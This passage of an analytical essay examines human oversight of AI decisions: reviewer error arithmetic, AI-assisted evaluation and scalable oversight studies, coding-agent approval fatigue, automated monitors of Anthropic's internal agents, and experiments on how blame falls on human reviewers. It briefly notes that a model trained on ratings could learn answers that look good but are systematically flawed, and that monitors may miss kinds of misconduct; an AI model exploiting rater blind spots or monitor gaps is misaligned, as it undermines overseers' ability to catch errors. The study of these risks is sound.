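Control comes in degrees, and neither account gives a threshold. Sterz and colleagues write that a reviewer must be effective enough for her context, but they treat how much is enough as beyond the scope of their paper. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the required level depends on the setting. For instance, a robot in a hospital should respond to signs of human distress more reliably than one in a shop.

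Some flexibility is sensible, because wrongly refusing a parking permit does less harm than wrongly refusing housing support. But flexibility makes the conditions hard to enforce. An agency whose reviewers catch one in ten wrong letters can claim that its reviewers have some causal power and some epistemic access, and neither account sets a numerical minimum for either.

The agency could at least roughly estimate how well Ruth's approval tracks the facts by putting letters with known errors into her queue and measuring the share she rejects. Someone would still have to decide whether catching 60 percent of them is good enough when people may lose their homes because of the ones she misses. That decision depends on how bad the harm is and what more checking would cost, and Ruth can't make it because she doesn't set her own quota.

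## When AI also prepares the evidence the human judges by

Ruth can check a letter against the payslips, which the software didn't write. People who evaluate AI systems often have to rely on summaries, critiques or checks made by another AI, or even by the one they are evaluating. This is called AI-assisted evaluation. It can show a reviewer errors she would have missed, but it also lets the assisting AI influence what she looks at.

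### Why developers need the help

AI companies train chatbots partly on human ratings. People score the chatbot's answers, and the company trains a second model to predict those scores, then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If the raters regularly miss some kind of mistake, the training won't discourage it and may even encourage it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that a model could learn to give answers that look good but are systematically flawed.

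Some of the work is too hard for the raters. The OpenAI paper *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) claimed that language models had already passed the point at which typical people can consistently evaluate their output unaided. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) adds that even experts in the subject often find it difficult to check an AI's solution. Researchers call the search for remedies "scalable oversight". Proposals include AI-written critiques and debate, in which two AIs argue before a less capable judge.

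AI also produces too much for people to check. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least three-quarters of the companies' new code. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Bodkin and colleagues also quote one OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, describing his own habits: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

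### One evaluation, step by step

Saunders and colleagues recorded exactly what the human evaluators saw in their experiment. Each evaluator got a passage of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words, a question about it and a short answer. She had to list every fault she could find in the answer and score the answer from 1 to 7. In one of the paper's examples, the answer said a story was set in a medieval kingdom but didn't mention that the kingdom was in a video game.

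The last row below wasn't part of the experiment. It describes what a developer would do with such scores.

| Step | What happens | Who chose what the human sees |
|---|---|---|
| The model's work | A model answers the question about the passage | The researchers chose the passage, other evaluators wrote the question, and the model produced the answer |
| The AI's critique | The same model writes eight critiques of the answer and scores each for helpfulness | The model determined which faults appear. The researchers decided to remove duplicates and sort the rest by the model's own scores |
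| The human's judgment | The evaluator adopts, edits or ignores the critiques, adds her own and scores the answer | The evaluator decides how much of the passage to read, under instructions to read only as much as she needs |
| Use | The developer trains a model on the scores, or a manager consults them before a release | The developer decides which answers a human scores at all, and how to summarise the scores for the manager |

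The evaluator has the passage in front of her and can check any critique against it. But the same model wrote both the answer and the first list of its possible faults, already ranked. Most of the faults that assisted evaluators reported came directly from the model's critiques, and the evaluators edited only 15.3 percent of the critiques they adopted.

That could mean the assisted evaluators adopted critiques without thinking. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had some people write deliberately misleading answers and then judge whether the faults that others reported in them were real. The writers accepted 71 percent of the faults reported by assisted evaluators and 73 percent of those reported by unassisted ones. So the assisted evaluators don't seem to have accepted worse criticisms than they would have written themselves.

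The manager in the last step is in a weaker position. She approves the release, but she may see only an average score, with no passage to compare it with.

### What AI critiques add

AI assistance can give a reviewer more real control. She can't act on an error she doesn't know about. An AI that points it out gives her that knowledge, which Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. If a second program marked every payslip that appeared twice in a file, Ruth could confirm the fault in seconds.

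With AI critiques, evaluators found about 50 percent more faults and took only slightly longer. Some of the extra faults were minor, so a better test is how often evaluators found the flaws that people had planted in the misleading answers. Unassisted evaluators found these 27 percent of the time and assisted ones 45 percent, a large improvement that still left more than half undetected.

McAleese and colleagues tried the idea on code by training a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on programs. They paid contractors to hide bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written, then asked other contractors to review them. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent around 50 minutes on each review, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs. On code with errors that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred the AI's critiques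 to human ones in 63 percent of cases.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but they reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. The contractors often left CriticGPT's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own, so they mainly removed false alarms and did much less to catch what CriticGPT had missed.

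In that paper, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, people who saw the critique marked the answer down substantially in 24 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for second raters who saw no critique. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the 24 percent covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and some raters may have believed a critique that was wrong.

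*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested people on tasks that an AI did better. On mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, a small model answered 46 percent correctly and the people did worse. When the people critiqued the model's answers instead of working from scratch, they were right 53 percent of the time, and when they critiqued the model's critiques, 56 percent. This suggests that people can usefully judge work they could not have produced, which is the hope behind scalable oversight. But they were still wrong on 44 percent of the questions at that last stage, and their confidence generally rose from one stage to the next.

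An AI critic also helps only with the faults it describes. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at telling good answers from bad ones than at explaining what was wrong with the bad ones, with no clear sign that this gap shrank in larger models. McAleese and colleagues add that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new ones. They tested critics on short pieces of code, but a serious bug in a real program can be spread over many files.

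Bodkin and colleagues report no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Companies routinely use AI to review code and watch other AIs, but that is weaker evidence for the method than a controlled test would be.

### When a review adds errors

A review can leave more errors than it found. In this example, which uses invented numbers, Ruth reviews 1,000 verdicts in a five-day week, and 30 of them are wrong. She catches 20 percent of the wrong ones, so she corrects 6 and leaves 24. She also wrongly reverses 1 percent of the 970 right ones, which adds 9.7 errors on average. Claimants therefore face an average of 33.7 errors, slightly more than the 30 they would have faced without her review.

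Now suppose the vendor improves the software until only 3 verdicts in 1,000 are wrong, a tenth as many as before. If Ruth still works the same way, she corrects 0.6 of the wrong verdicts on average and reverses almost 10 right ones, which raises the number of errors from 3 to 12.4. Her review now does more harm than it did before the software improved.

To see when a review helps, let *e* be the AI's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of right verdicts that she wrongly reverses. For every verdict she sees, she removes *e* × *d* errors on average and adds (1 − *e*) × *f*. The review reduces errors only if she removes more than she adds, which means

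*d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

Ruth is 20 times as likely to reverse a wrong verdict as a right one, so her *d*/*f* is 20. At that ratio, her review reduces errors only if the software gets more than about 4.8 percent of cases wrong. If 30 verdicts in 1,000 are wrong, she needs a ratio above 32.3. If 3 are wrong, she needs more than 332, and even catching every error wouldn't be enough if she still reversed 1 percent of the right verdicts.

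The physicians in the heart-sound experiment were in a similar position at the start, when the AI was still more accurate than their final answers.

AI assistance can help a reviewer catch more wrong verdicts and reverse fewer right ones. If a checking tool let Ruth catch 60 percent of the wrong verdicts and wrongly reverse only 0.1 percent of the right ones, 30 errors would fall to about 13, and 3 errors would fall to 2.2. But a tool that gave many false alarms might lead her to catch 60 percent of the wrong verdicts and reverse 3 percent of the right ones. Then 30 errors would rise to 41, even though she caught three times as many as before. CriticGPT's invented bugs therefore matter as much as the real ones it found.

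Ruth signs all 1,000 letters either way, so her signature doesn't show whether she prevented errors that week or added them.

The formula leaves out several things that could change the conclusion, including that some errors do more harm than others. If approving a wrong verdict does ten times as much harm as reversing a right one, the ratio Ruth needs falls from 32.3 to 3.2, and her original review is well worth having. With the better software, she would need a ratio of about 33, so her review still wouldn't be worth having.

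The formula also treats the software's error rate as fixed. A vendor that knows someone checks the verdicts may be more careful, or less careful if it expects the reviewer to take the blame. If the agency learns from the errors Ruth catches, one override could lead to a fix that prevents hundreds of wrong letters.

It also uses a single figure for the share of errors she catches, which can hide errors that the checking tool misses because it has the same flaw as the software. Suppose 20 of the 30 wrong verdicts come from duplicate payslips, and both programs read the same faulty list of payments. The tool might find nine of the other ten errors and none of the duplicates. A vendor who tested it only on other kinds of error would report that it catches 90 percent, but it would catch only 30 percent of the errors in Ruth's cases.

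### Approving a coding agent's actions

A coding agent is an AI that writes programs and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, long asked users by default to approve each command or file change, which made each user a ratifier dozens or even hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

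Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show that they are careless, because most commands are probably safe and a perfectly attentive user might approve just as many. But users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous, but the difference suggests that they engage more with a readable proposal than with a stream of commands.

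Anthropic also had a research vendor run a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

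The classifier alone would have stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands. Requiring human approval as well would have raised that to 943, because the humans caught only six that the classifier had let through. By this measure the human approval added almost nothing, but it would still have produced a record that somebody had agreed to each command.

These figures call for caution because the testers weren't risking their own code and the company was making the case for a change to its product. The test also gives only *d*, the share of dangerous commands that each caught, and not *f*, the share of safe commands that each would have blocked, so it can't show which is better overall. Anthropic offers some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for,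 compared with 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. But an AI model did the grading, and users who approve commands by hand may be doing riskier work.

In August 2026, Anthropic began making the classifier the default for many users. Some change of this kind was likely because, as Baum and colleagues point out, carefully reviewing every action an agent takes would defeat the purpose of having one. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. These are the approvals for which people could face the most blame, and they now have less practice at reviewing. Bainbridge described the same problem in plant operators.

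### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Programmers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this practice at one software company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company met the goal in ten months, by which time it was labelling about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored.

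The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

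An approval without a comment can follow a careful reading, because good code may need no comment. The company also didn't undo a larger share of its changes than before, although one would expect it to if many more bad ones had been getting through. The AI reviewers may have been catching enough of the errors, or the errors may not have surfaced yet. He and colleagues take the stable figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that the figures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain. The study covers a single company that was unusually keen on AI, and it doesn't measure how far the human reviewers relied on the AI's comments.

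The pattern extends beyond one company. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) looked at pull requests by AI agents in popular public projects. About 61 percent had no recorded review, though maintainers may have read some of these without leaving a trace. Agents also wrote about 72 percent of the review comments on the agents' pull requests. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, people wrote fewer review comments per line as the amount of code grew.

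Reviewers may also be losing the skills they need. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which using AI to learn a new programming library left developers worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. A reviewer needs those skills to notice when an AI's "no problems found" is wrong.

### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figures use a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic says Claude hasn't reached full autonomy in any area it measured.

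At the "leads" level, according to the definition that Bodkin and colleagues quote, the AI does most of a task from a general request while a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". They point out that the human doesn't have to understand what she approves, and they call approval without comprehension meaningless. That is a little too strong, because someone can reasonably approve code she doesn't fully understand if it passes tests that she does understand and has reason to trust. But if an AI wrote the tests too, most of her evidence again comes from AI.

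Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, and has acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company also concedes that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. The ratings could be too high or too low, and an outsider can't tell which without the records. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own staff's, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

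The same publication shows that little of the agents' activity reaches a human monitor. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks each action before it happens, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system later reviews transcripts of the work and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of these go to humans, Mint reports.

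Business Today reports that one or two in every 1,000 transcripts are flagged, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. If so, humans receive about one transcript in every one to two million. No staff could read them all, and a reviewer with only a few cases can study each one far more thoroughly than Ruth studies a letter. But automated systems choose which 50 transcripts the reviewers see. If those systems fail to recognise some kind of misconduct, the reviewers won't see it, however carefully they read.

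### Who would answer for a wrong evaluation

Suppose an AI-assisted evaluation concludes that a model is safe to release, a manager approves it, and the model then causes serious harm. There seems to be no well-documented case yet of an individual reviewer taking the blame for such a mistake. Public criticism has so far mostly targeted the companies. Ghaffary reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His accusation wasn't about one wrong evaluation, so it is only weak evidence about whom people would blame for one.

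Several writers predict that individuals will be blamed. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, cites Elish and predicts that people will be tempted to blame whoever made the final decision. It mentions that Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The senior engineer could be a real safeguard or a moral crumple zone, depending on how many changes she has to approve and what else she has to do that day.

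Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that calling AI systems "autonomous" draws attention away from the people who designed and deployed them, and exposes the workers who correct the systems' output to liability. They don't measure how often this happens. Bodkin and colleagues propose that whoever directed a piece of research and accepted its results should be accountable for all of it, however much of the work an AI did. They don't predict who will be held accountable in practice. Their proposal is fair if that person also had the time and knowledge to judge the results. Otherwise, like Ruth, she would take the blame for results she wasn't able to judge.

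Some people in the chain are more exposed to blame than others. A contractor who scores answers for training contributes one score among thousands, so a later failure would be hard to trace to her. An engineer who approves a pull request is easier to trace, because her name and the time are recorded with the approval. If the code later fails and an AI reviewer had found no problems, she can at least say that she relied on a tool her employer gave her. But if the reviewer had flagged the fault among forty false alarms that she rightly dismissed, the record will show that she had a warning and ignored it.

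## Whom observers, jurors and overseers blame

An engineer who dismissed the one correct warning among forty false ones would probably look careless to anyone who read the record later. Psychologists test guesses like this with vignettes, which are short written cases. They vary one detail at random and keep the harm the same. If readers of two versions blame the human differently, that detail is the likely reason. Real accidents rarely allow this comparison because they differ in too many ways.

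Elish's idea suggests that people will blame the human more than that person's control over the result warrants, and that they will blame the technology and its makers less than they would if no human were involved.

### Two drivers who both make a mistake

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about cars with two drivers. The first driver steers, and the second watches and is supposed to step in if the first makes a mistake. Either can be a human or a machine. In one story, the first driver heads for a pedestrian, the second does nothing, and the pedestrian dies. When the machine drives and the human watches, this is roughly what happened in Tempe and in Ruth's office, where she let the software's error through.

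In the first study, 786 Americans recruited online rated each driver's blame and causal role from 0 to 100. When both drivers had made a mistake, humans were rated about 17 points higher than machines. A machine at the wheel was rated 68 if another machine was watching and 57 if a human was, although it did the same thing in both stories. In the second study, which had 779 participants, a machine was rated 76 when it drove alone and about 60 with a human watching. These averages combine ratings of the car with ratings of the company behind it. The results are close to what Elish describes, since merely adding a human to watch reduced the blame placed on the technology.

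The difference in blame between human and machine was smaller in later studies. On a 100-point scale, it was about 11 points when 375 people read realistic newspaper reports of a crash, and only 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Though small, the 2.6-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and 33 of 40 demographic groups tended to blame the human more. Neither study included a car without a human, so neither could test whether the human's presence protected the machine from blame. The evidence that it did comes from the first two studies, which Awad and colleagues ran in 2017, before the Tempe crash.

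In another version, the first driver was on a safe course and the second wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants put most of the blame on the second driver, whether it was a human or a machine. Humans drew extra blame when both drivers had made a mistake, which is nearly always the situation when someone approves an AI verdict that turns out to be wrong.

### A manual mode that nobody had time to use

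People judge whether someone did something wrong by what they think she could have done instead. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) tested whether people blame someone more for an AI's mistake just because she could in theory have taken over, in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*.

Dinerstein's *The Illusion of Control* (2024) describes the cases that Arnestad and colleagues used in their experiments on blame. In one experiment, 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car that swerves into traffic in 2035 and severely injures two people. The car is safer than a human driver. Half of the participants read that it could only drive itself, and the other half that it had a manual mode, which the owner had chosen not to use. Those who read about the manual mode condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable. Experiments with a surgical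 robot, an AI that reads X-rays and a stock-picking program gave similar results. They also report that the extra blame appears even when the person lacks the time or ability to take control.

Another 454 Americans read about an autonomous car that injured a child. A manual mode made participants see the human as more of a cause of the accident and think she could have prevented it. It increased the blame she received even when participants had read that the AI was less likely than a person to make mistakes. So someone who sensibly lets a safer AI drive may still be blamed for not intervening when it fails.

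Ruth's reject button resembles the car's manual mode. Whoever looks into the refusal can easily imagine her pressing it, but not so easily the other 199 letters. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because Ruth did not choose the software. The car's owner freely chose the autonomous mode, and participants may have blamed him for that choice as well as for not intervening.

The manual mode also shifted only part of the blame to the user. In each of the four settings, participants held the manufacturer or the hospital more liable than the user. This evidence fits a moral crumple zone in which the user takes some of the blame better than one in which the user takes all of it.

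In a separate experiment with 97 Americans, most wanted a manual mode even if it cost 10 percent more and the car drove better without it. Public demand for a human who can step in may therefore be part of the reason there is a person for the public to blame later.

### Sharing responsibility for a bad loan

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) examined responsibility in office work rather than driving. Its four experiments, with 1,801 participants in total, used a story in which a bank paired an employee with either a colleague or an AI to process loans. An internal investigation later found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. Nothing in the story indicated which team member was at fault. Participants assigned responsibility using sliders, with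 100 meaning that the employee was fully responsible. In some versions, they imagined being the employee.

| Experiment | Participants | Person judged | Responsibility with an AI partner | Responsibility with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | Another employee | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| 2, minor harm | | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
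| 3 | 296 | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4, observer's view | 601 in both versions | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4, own view | | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 |

In every comparison, participants assigned the human more responsibility when the partner was an AI. They even took more responsibility themselves, although they could have blamed the AI. Nyilasy and colleagues attributed a little under half of the effect in the second experiment to perceived autonomy. Participants thought that an AI has less freedom to choose what it does, so they concluded that the human must have exercised discretion. Whether the AI seemed to have a mind made no detectable difference.

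This inference could be unfair to Ruth. Observers would assume she has discretion because her partner is a program, even though the program and the quota removed most of it.

However, the experiments don't show that the blame was excessive. Without further information, an even split is the obvious answer for two human employees, but not for a human and a program, because many people think a program can't be morally responsible for anything. The slider gave participants no way to blame the vendor or the bank's managers. The experiments also covered only banking and were not preregistered.

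The way researchers ask about blame can change the answer. Joo, in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blame an AI more if it seems to have a human-like mind. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, participants also blamed the company less in that case, but only when they had to divide the blame on a slider instead of rating each party separately. A slider shows which party people blame more, but it may partly cause the drop in the other party's blame.

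### When observers know how little the human did

One experiment suggests the opposite. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (Liu and Li, 2026), 300 adults aged 18 to 35 read about a legal decision that gave too little weight to mitigating information. They rated the human reviewer and the AI separately on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What the human did | Human's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
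|---|---|---|
| Assessed the evidence and decided, with AI only searching and organising documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Could inspect the evidence and revise or reject the AI's recommendation | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Mainly checked for obvious procedural errors before confirming | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The reviewer in the last row has the job most like Ruth's in any of these experiments. Participants held that reviewer less responsible than the AI, and less responsible than a reviewer who had really decided. The numbers in the middle column fall, so people don't automatically blame the last human to handle a decision.

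The study has serious weaknesses, which Liu and Li describe. The three versions differed in several ways at once, the surviving records don't show exactly how the survey assigned people to them, and nobody can now find out why 18 of the 318 candidates dropped out. But the difference between the first and last rows is large, and the 18 missing people probably don't fully explain it.

This result and the one from the bank could both be right. Liu and Li told their participants how little the reviewer did. The participants in the bank experiments didn't have that information, so they made an assumption about who had been free to choose. The lawyer who opens Ruth's file lacks it too, because the file contains an approval and a time stamp but no record of a quota. If this explanation is correct, a note in the file that she had two minutes and 24 seconds for the claim might reduce the blame she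 receives more than any argument about automation. Researchers could test this by giving people her file with and without the note.

### Whether a physician's presence protects the hospital

An institution might hope to be blamed less if a human works alongside its AI. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked people how responsible they held a hospital for a medical mishap, and how likely they would be to complain or take legal action. In their first experiment, with 299 people, nearly all in the UK, the hospital's average rating was 5.80 when an AI had worked alone, 5.10 when a physician and an AI had worked together and 4.67 when a physician had worked alone.

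The second experiment had 602 participants and distinguished three kinds of collaboration. Judging by their names, these were working independently, working one after the other, and working interactively.

| Who was involved | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of complaint | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
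| Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician only | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Interactive collaboration, in which the physician really worked with the AI, reduced the hospital's responsibility to almost the same level as when a physician worked alone. The other two kinds of collaboration made no reliable difference compared with using the AI alone. Managers therefore have reason to doubt that a physician's signature will satisfy the public if the physician is merely part of the process.

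Choi and colleagues asked about the hospital, not the physician, so some of the blame the hospital avoided may have gone to her. Their results are therefore evidence about whether a human's involvement reduces blame on the institution, but not about who is blamed instead.

### Mock jurors and the missed abnormality

Patients sometimes sue radiologists for missing abnormalities on scans that an AI may also have read. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how much the AI's answer matters to potential jurors. Their first study, published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025, consisted of two experiments with 652 and 682 participants. According to Medicine@Brown (2025), the cases involved a stroke patient whose radiologist missed bleeding in the brain, and a patient who died after a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest and treatment came late.

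AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were more likely to find the radiologist legally culpable if the AI had spotted the abnormality. In that version, 72.9 percent of jurors judged against the radiologist, according to AZmed, which sells AI for radiology. Jurors were more lenient if the AI had missed the abnormality too. Bernstein warned in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something an AI had found could be worse for a radiologist legally than missing it without AI.

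This is partly reasonable, because a correct warning shows that the abnormality was detectable and gave the radiologist a reason to look again. But the jurors knew that the AI was right, and the radiologist did not. If half of the scans an AI flags are normal, a radiologist who accepted every flag would be wrong about half of them, so doing the job properly includes dismissing some flags.

2 Minute Medicine reports that jurors sided with the patient less often when the case gave the AI's false discovery rate (the share of flagged scans that are actually normal) and false omission rate (the share of scans the AI calls clear that actually contain an abnormality). A high false discovery rate makes it easier to excuse someone who dismissed a flag. A low false omission rate makes it easier to excuse someone who agreed that a scan was clear, because the AI was usually right about clear scans. Similarly,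 the engineer with forty false alarms benefits if the record includes them as well as the alarm she should have heeded.

The second study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), had 282 participants and varied what the radiologist did. In its scenario, a 50-year-old comes to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist concludes that there is no bleeding. The patient gets a blood-thinning drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

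In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Of the 142 people who read this, 106, or 75 percent, thought that he had failed in his duty of care. In the other version, he read the scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Only 74 of 140, or 53 percent, found against him. (Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as almost 50 percent more likely to side against the radiologist who read once, but these counts give 41 percent.)

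The radiologist who read the scan twice was wrong both times, so the extra reading did not help the patient. Jurors may have taken the first reading as proof that he had used his own judgment, or just given him credit for the extra effort. The study did not examine their reasons.

A hospital that introduced double reading could lose fewer lawsuits without missing fewer bleeds. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians who had to answer before they saw the AI's advice were no better than the others at resisting it when it was wrong. For Ruth, the equivalent would be to decide each claim before opening the draft, but she would then be doing most of the work that the agency bought the software to avoid.

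### Why agreeing can be the safer choice

If the AI's agreement makes jurors more lenient, a reviewer who wants to protect herself has a reason to agree with the AI. Earlier evidence came from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), a survey of 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated that study and extended it to Germany.

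Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the physician had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the physician's decision was, from 1 to 7. The table below groups the ratings by the dose the patient received, to separate the effect of the AI's support from the effect of the treatment choice.

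| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The article prints one of the physicians' ratings as 60.07, which must be a misprint for 6.07.)

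The Americans rated either dose 0.42 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. All three groups rated both doses as more reasonable with the AI's support, although two of the German differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The physicians gave that support the most weight when the dose was non-standard. They know the work, so the preference for agreement isn't just a layperson's mistake. The effects are modest, though, and even the lowest average rating is on the reasonable side of the scale.

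A simple calculation shows how such a preference could change what a reviewer does. Suppose that Ruth thinks there is a probability *q* that a verdict is wrong, and that she would take *k* times as much blame for a wrong override as for a wrong approval. If she approves, her expected blame is *q*. If she overrides, it is *k*(1 − *q*). Overriding is safer for her only if

*q* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

If people blamed both mistakes equally, *k* would be 1, and she would be safer overriding whenever she thought the verdict was more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override brought one and a half times the blame, she would have to be more than 60 percent sure that the verdict was wrong, and if it brought three times the blame, more than 75 percent. She would then be safer approving some letters that she thought were probably wrong. The calculation assumes that both mistakes do equal harm and are equally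 likely to come to light, and real reviewers also care about things other than blame. But a recruiting director whom Lee and colleagues interviewed described the same pressure, saying that departing from the AI's recommendation was the choice that needed defending.

Awad and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that people might learn to leave a machine's mistakes uncorrected so that the blame would fall on the machine. They mentioned suspicions that judges over-rely on risk scores for that reason. In Penn State's account, Baird describes the pressure on radiologists: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". He expects this pressure to cause patients unnecessary follow-up tests and anxiety, because the safest response to an alarm, for the radiologist, is to act on it.

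That applies to only one kind of disagreement, since the jurors judged radiologists who had dismissed a correct alarm. A radiologist who wrongly reports a bleed that the AI did not flag usually causes an extra scan and no lawsuit, so she has less to fear from disagreeing. In a benefits office, the pressure to agree could work against claimants. If Ruth overrides a refusal and the man turns out not to qualify, an auditor will find that she paid him against the software's advice. If she approves a wrong refusal, she can at least say that the software recommended it. No experiment has tested this case.

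In these results, a person can be blamed less for approving a wrong AI verdict than for wrongly overriding a correct one. This conflicts with a simple version of the crumple-zone idea, in which the person who approves a wrong verdict always gets the most blame. Awad and colleagues compared the human with the machine, whereas the juror studies compared one human with another, so the findings are compatible. A reviewer can take more blame than the software whose error she approved, and still less than she would have taken for a wrong override. This combination is worse than either result suggests alone, because she shares the blame for the software's errors and also has an incentive not to challenge it.

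### The limits of written cases

Mock jurors read a short text alone and answer a few questions, while real jurors, like those in the Miami case against Tesla, hear evidence from both sides and have to agree on a verdict. Real jurors may learn that the AI gave many false alarms even if the first account they heard omitted this. According to Penn State, most malpractice cases settle out of court, so jurors influence a reviewer, if at all, largely through what lawyers and hospitals expect jurors to do.

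Participants also know that nobody was really hurt. Awad and colleagues note that research is divided on how well hypothetical answers predict real ones. The largest mismatches are mostly in people's predictions of their own behavior, which is somewhat reassuring for studies of how they judge others. But public anger also depends on press coverage and on emotional details that researchers leave out of a controlled story. Elish's claim was about such coverage, so these experiments test the psychology behind her claim more than the claim itself.

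Vignettes are better at showing the direction of an effect than its size. Awad and colleagues found differences of between 2.6 and 17 points when they asked much the same question. Participants' ratings also have no consequences for them. An employer could assign Ruth 65 points of blame without having decided whether to dismiss her, and none of these studies examined whether blame led to such decisions.

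### What the overseers feel

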